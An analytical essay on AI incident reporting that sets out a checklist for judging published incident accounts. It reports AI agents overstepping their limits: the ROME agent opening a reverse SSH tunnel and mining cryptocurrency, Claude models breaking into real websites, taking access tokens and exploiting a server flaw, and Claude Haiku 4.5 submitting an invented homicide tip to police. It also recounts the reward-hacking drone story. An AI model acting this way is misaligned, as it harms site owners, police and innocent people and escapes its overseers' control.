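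Chinese developers sometimes describe incidents inside technical papers. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team linked to Alibaba, mainly covers the software and training methods behind an agent model called ROME, but a short section on safety data describes agents that acted outside their sandbox during reinforcement learning.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong network setting or an outside attacker. When the alerts kept returning, the team compared the alert times with the training records. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to it.

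In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a network that lets an outside machine send commands in. The paper also reports that computing power meant for training was used to mine cryptocurrency. None of the task prompts included instructions to do either.

The matching times and logs are good evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic. It is less clear why the agent took them. The passage includes no transcripts, commands or written reasoning, and doesn't give the number of episodes or the amount of computing power lost. It first describes traffic "consistent with" mining and then treats mining as established, without explaining what confirmed it.

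The passage doesn't rule out malicious software as the cause of the mining. The team built its training tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories. If one of these contained a hidden mining program, an agent could have started it by installing software it needed for its task. The logs would still show the agent taking the step that led to the mining, but the agent would have done so by accident, not to make money. There is no direct evidence for this explanation either, and it doesn't explain the tunnel as easily.

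The paper calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of training, which suggests they served some goal the agent had, but it also says the tasks didn't require them. Both could be true if the agent had learned that more access and computing power are generally useful, but the team would need replays or comparisons with other models to show that it had. Retellings in which an AI decided to earn its own money go well beyond the published evidence.

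The setup clearly contributed. The tunnel could not have worked if the sandbox had blocked outgoing connections, and the team learned of the problem from the cloud provider's firewall, not from its own monitoring of the agent. The incident therefore resembles the American cases, which also required both an open route and a model that used it.

No incident law would clearly have required a report. ROME was almost certainly trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the American state laws wouldn't have applied even to a developer in California. China's thresholds would have required large losses. The team published the episode because it explained why they had created new safety training data. Other incidents may similarly be described in papers whose titles don't mention them, or may have gone unpublished because no team needed them to explain its work.

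### Where the laboratories and reporters are

Even if every country had the same law, the United States would probably produce the most reports. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and they run many of the long, unsupervised tests in which these incidents happened. If American companies ran 80% of such tests worldwide, and models everywhere misbehaved equally often, about 80% of the incidents would be American.

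It is also unclear which country an incident belongs to. The attacks that AISI reported came from American models in British tests. OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki as a message board, and one of them breached an Australian government website. A table of incidents by country could list each of these under the developer's country, the tester's or the victim's, and the ranking would depend on that choice. If the table used the tester's country, Britain would look like a source of incidents even though the models were American.

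Journalists add another imbalance. Reuters, Axios and Fortune broke or developed many of the year's stories in English, often with help from American researchers and former employees. Someone inside a Chinese or Korean company is less likely to know those reporters, and a story in a local newspaper may never reach the databases that depend on searches and news feeds. The ROME paper was in English, which made the mining episode much easier for foreign readers to find. They would not have seen an equivalent paragraph in a Chinese company's internal report.

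### A common format for reports

The OECD has tried to make reports from different places comparable. In February 2025 it published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, which lists 29 pieces of information for a report, seven of them mandatory. They include the harm and its severity, the people affected, the industry, and the AI system and its task. The framework is voluntary, so governments can choose whether to add it to their own rules. The European Commission has said it wants its guidance on serious incidents in high-risk AI systems to be consistent with the OECD's work.

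If jurisdictions used shared fields, regulators could recognise a breach that a developer reported in California, New York and Brussels as one event instead of counting it three times. Researchers could also compare incidents by type of harm without relying on a language model to infer the category from news articles.

A common format wouldn't make countries collect reports of the same events. California would not require a report of the intrusion in the worked example if the model had hidden nothing. The Commission might receive one, depending on the research exemption, and China's regulator would probably receive none. China is also not a member of the OECD, so it had less influence over the framework and has less reason to adopt it.

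Governments would need to agree on a reporting threshold as well as a form. One option is to require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside the developer's control, even if no one was hurt or the model was being tested. This rule would have covered the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the companies Anthropic's models attacked, and no one would have had to decide first what the models intended. It would still have missed the ROME incident if the agent reached only its developer's own systems. Like every existing rule, it would also depend on the developer finding the incident.

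## What can a reader without the logs conclude from a single report?

Governments keep most official incident reports confidential, so a reader usually has only a news article or the company's own post. Without the logs and the model, nobody can replay the run or test another model in the same situation. A published account may still contain enough detail to establish whether anything happened, and sometimes to tell how much choice the setup left the model.

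### Six questions for a published account

The order of the questions matters because an early answer can make later ones unnecessary. For example, if the reported behaviour did not occur, the reader doesn't need to ask how often it occurs.

| Question | Answers that count against the model | Answers that point elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Did the event happen outside a test? | Yes, on real systems during ordinary work | No, researchers staged it, or it never happened |
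| What instructions and permissions did the model have? | A clear limit, which it crossed | False or vague instructions, or an order to do what it did |
| Did it have an approved way to stop? | Yes, and it carried on | No, or the command for stopping did not work |
| How many runs did anyone search to find this one? | A few dozen | Millions |
| Did other models do the same? | No, they held back in the same situation | Yes, nearly all of them |
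| Who checked the account, and what did its author stand to gain? | Outsiders with the logs blame the model, or its own developer does | Only a rival blames it, or a customer with mistakes of their own to explain |

"It was only a test" is a good answer to the first question only if every system involved was simulated. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 began as tests and reached real companies.

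News stories often leave out the number of runs. Anthropic's account of the attacks during AISI's security tests gave both the total and the number affected, so readers could see that the behaviour was common in that exercise. A story with no total shows only that the behaviour is possible. If someone found the case by searching millions of runs, then by Bayes' rule it gives readers little reason to think worse of the model.

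Incident reports also rarely compare the model with others, but a reader can look for similar cases elsewhere. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) links to a case involving Google's Gemini, which guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May. Google says the model stopped each time. Claude and OpenAI's models are therefore not the only ones to have broken into real sites during such tests, though stopping promptly would be an important difference if Google's account is right. Google disclosed the episode only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, which is a reason for some caution.

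The answer to the question about checking mainly affects how far to trust the other answers. Readers can occasionally do some of the checking themselves. For example, Anthropic published the transcript of Mythos 5's break-in so that others could build on its analysis.

When a report leaves a question unanswered, the reader should be less confident rather than guess the answer from the headline. It also helps to judge separately whether the event happened, what caused it and how common it is, because the evidence for each can differ greatly. The percentages for the four cases below are rough judgements, not calculations.

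### The Air Force drone

The 2023 story of a drone that "killed" its operator fails the first question because the event never happened, even in a test. In Colonel Hamilton's telling, the drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missiles, but its operator sometimes ordered it not to fire. In his account, the drone killed the operator for preventing it from earning points. When its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

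The US Air Force had an interest in denying the story, so its denial alone would not be conclusive. But Hamilton's talk was the only evidence that anyone had run the simulation, and he withdrew the claim. A reader can be about 98% confident that there was no incident.

Even if the Air Force had run the simulation, the story would have been weak evidence of a drone turning on its operator. Its drone does what earns it points, so the fault lies largely with whoever wrote the scoring rule. Hamilton said afterwards that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. That is a reasonable argument about reward design, but later experiments on reward hacking support it much better than this story does.

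### The school gun alert

On 20 October 2025, gun-detection software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's empty crisp packet for a weapon. The principal wrote to families that the school system's security department had reviewed and cancelled the alert after confirming there was no gun. She had also reported the matter to the school's police officer, who asked the local precinct for help. Police handcuffed and searched the 16-year-old and found no weapon. He said they had pointed guns at him.

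This happened in ordinary use, and nobody disputes that the software was wrong. The software only flags objects that look like guns and has no task to abandon, so the questions about instructions and stopping hardly apply to it. They apply better to the people, who had an approved way to stop. The security staff used it, but the cancellation did not prevent the police response.

A school can learn little about a detector's quality from one false alert. Guns are so rare in schools that most alerts will be false even if the detector is good. To judge it, the school would need to know how many false alerts each camera produces in a year and how many real guns the detector misses.

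The detection and the failure to act on the cancellation were both causes, since police would not have come if either had not happened. The failure to act was probably the more serious fault, because anyone who installs such a system has to expect false alerts. A reader can be about 90% confident of that, because the school and the company broadly agreed on the order of events despite their different interests.

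Omnilert, which makes the software, said the process had "functioned as intended". That may be true of the software and the review that followed, but the process also included the steps between an alert and the arrival of armed police. If a cancelled alert can still bring officers to a school, the procedure needs fixing, even if everyone acted in good faith.

### The intelligence report on a Chinese ship

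In September 2026, CNN described a case in which someone used AI to help prepare an intelligence report on a Chinese ship, and the report contained a false finding. People had a chance to catch this error too, but they accepted it.

A reader can therefore be about 90% confident that the human check failed, and perhaps 80% confident that the AI introduced the false finding, because otherwise its involvement would hardly have been worth reporting. But a model can produce a false statement by inventing it, by misreading a correct document, or by accurately repeating an incorrect one. People usually mean only the first when they say that an AI "hallucinated". An investigator would need the documents the model had and the text it produced to tell which of the three happened.

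The reviewers were clearly careless if the finding came with references they could have opened and they accepted it without checking. But if the software presented a conclusion without sources and they had only minutes to decide, the organisation had set up a review that was unlikely to work.

The episode is poor evidence about how often such errors occur. Intelligence agencies seldom publish their successes or failures, so an outsider can't compare one false finding with the number of reports in which the AI was right. The episode is still a good reason to ask how an agency reviews AI-assisted findings before anyone acts on them.

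### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026 describes several unintended actions on real websites. One of them, a false tip to the police, is the easiest to check because the police have given their own account.

Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. In one run, at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model submitted a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic noted that the site gave no description of the perpetrator and that the model had left the name and contact fields empty.

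The police's findings fit Anthropic's account. According to the Associated Press report *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (Fortune, 2026), police found the tip in the website's records after Anthropic told them about it, and confirmed that it had gone to spam and that nobody had forwarded it. They did not explain why it went to spam, so it may have been luck that the tip did no harm.

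The police also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Most of the delay was in detection. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip, on 28 September, and nine more to tell the police. Anthropic's report dates the notification to 8 October and the police date it to 7 October, but the difference matters little because TechCrunch reported that the two also met on the 8th.

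The model's instructions are the best evidence about the cause. Anthropic had barred the model from buying anything, opening or logging in to accounts, giving personal data or sending anything "destructive", but says it had not forbidden submitting forms. The empty name and contact fields are consistent with the ban on personal data. If the model was following that ban, it would probably have followed a ban on forms too.

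However, Haiku 4.5 had invented the task itself. It could presumably have chosen something harmless, such as finding a date on the page, whereas some models in Anthropic's hacking exercises had an impossible task and no working way to give up. An invented witness statement can waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, so the ban on destructive submissions arguably covered it, and a careful person with the same instructions would not have sent it.

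Anthropic writes that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content" and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The task makes this plausible, though Anthropic adds that its view may change with further analysis. The police can confirm that they received the tip but not why Claude wrote it, so for now this explanation depends on Anthropic's interpretation of its own model.

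A reader can be about 99% confident that the tip was really submitted and was false, and about 85% confident that a ban on filling in forms would have prevented it. The reader should be only about 75% confident that a more careful model would not have submitted the tip under the original instructions, because nobody has published a comparison. The chance that the model was deceiving the police to pursue an aim of its own is probably below 5%. The case against the model would be much stronger if it had noted in its written reasoning that detectives might act on the tip, and weaker if most other models were shown to have filled in the same form.

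### The less publicised cases in the same report

The other cases in Anthropic's report received less attention but are stronger evidence against the models. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool on a university's website that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, and used it to copy the script's own code. A flaw in that code let it run commands on the server. Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. During a researcher's statistics project, Mythos 5 used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to get data without paying the fee.

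Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. These three cases fit that label, but the police tip does not fit it well because nothing was blocking the model. Even without an explicit instruction about stopping, an assistant on a statistics project can report that the data costs money.

These tasks also had nothing to do with hacking, as PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary (2026) points out. In the earlier break-ins, the models had been instructed to attack something, which partly excused their behaviour, but here they had no such instruction. In September, Anthropic judged that the misaligned behaviour in those break-ins was unlikely to arise in ordinary use. The October cases are much milder and don't contradict that judgement, but they show a similar tendency to press on in the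 kind of work that customers give these models every day.

The setup still contributed. According to PyTorchKR, Anthropic thinks clearer limits on targets, permitted actions and network access might have prevented some of the failures, though it acknowledges that vague tasks are common in real use. The websites also had weak security, but this is a better explanation of how the models got in than of why they tried. A reader can be about 85% confident that the models' own tendencies were an important cause.

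The extent of the harm is less certain. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact", but it did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing their vulnerabilities. These are good reasons, but outsiders cannot ask the victims what happened. Anthropic also says its new tools blocked every case in the report when it tested them, but it already knew about those cases, so the result shows little about whether the tools would block new ones. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight laboratory, found it encouraging that Anthropic had disclosed the cases voluntarily, and said that they underlined the need for independent verification.

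### Words that assume a cause

Some common words in headlines answer one of the six questions before the article has given any evidence.

"Escaped" implies that a model got through a barrier. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) correctly distinguishes OpenAI's models, which exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, from Anthropic's, whose containment had failed. For Anthropic's incidents, "used an internet connection left open by mistake" would be accurate.

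When a report says a model "believed" something, it presents the model's written statements as a fact about its state of mind. The Next Web wrote of Anthropic's break-ins that the environment had lied to the model by accident "and the model believed it", which makes the attacks sound like an honest mistake. But soon after Mythos 5 decided to publish its malicious package, it acknowledged in most of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. The wording "Claude wrote that the site was simulated" reports the statement without assuming that Claude believed it.

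The word "rogue" is already disputed in the OpenAI case. It fits the police tip even less well, because Anthropic had not ruled out using forms and could have run the exercise on saved copies of web pages.

"Glitch" errs in the other direction by suggesting a random fault that reveals nothing about the system. When Anthropic replayed its research model's deliberation, the model repeated its mistake 75% of the time, which is a stable tendency. The word doesn't suit the school alert either, because any detector normally produces false alarms and the school has to plan for them.

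The label "human error" fits nearly every incident, because somebody always chose the permissions, the task or the model. It is misleading when it implies that the AI behaved well, as in Amazon's statement that its interruption was user error and "not AI". It can also put the blame on one person for a mistake that the procedure made likely. A writer can avoid both problems by naming the act, for example "police came after security staff had cancelled the alert".

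### One headline rewritten

Headlines about the police tip both overstated and understated what happened. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, used a stronger word than the department's own, "unacceptable". PhillyVoice wrote that the tip showed how agents "can do as they're told and still cause trouble", although nobody had told Claude to invent a witness. CBS News was more careful in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), which attributed the claim to the police.

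The most instructive example is Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), whose headline continues: "It Filed a Fake Murder Tip With Police." Both sentences are defensible, but together they imply that Claude disobeyed a clear order. The order did not mention forms, and whether a false tip counts as "destructive" is a matter of judgement. "Fake murder tip" could also mean a tip about a murder that never took place. A headline that stays within the evidence would be:

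**Anthropic's Claude sent police an invented tip about a real homicide during a test**

Anthropic's report supports every part of this, and the police found the tip in their website's records. "Invented" describes the content without assigning a motive, and "during a test" makes clear that no customer had asked for the tip. The first paragraph should also say that the model's instructions did not ban the use of forms. It should attribute that to Anthropic, because the police could confirm only what reached their website. The same paragraph should say that Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip, since a reader who learns only about the instructions might excuse the company as well as the model.
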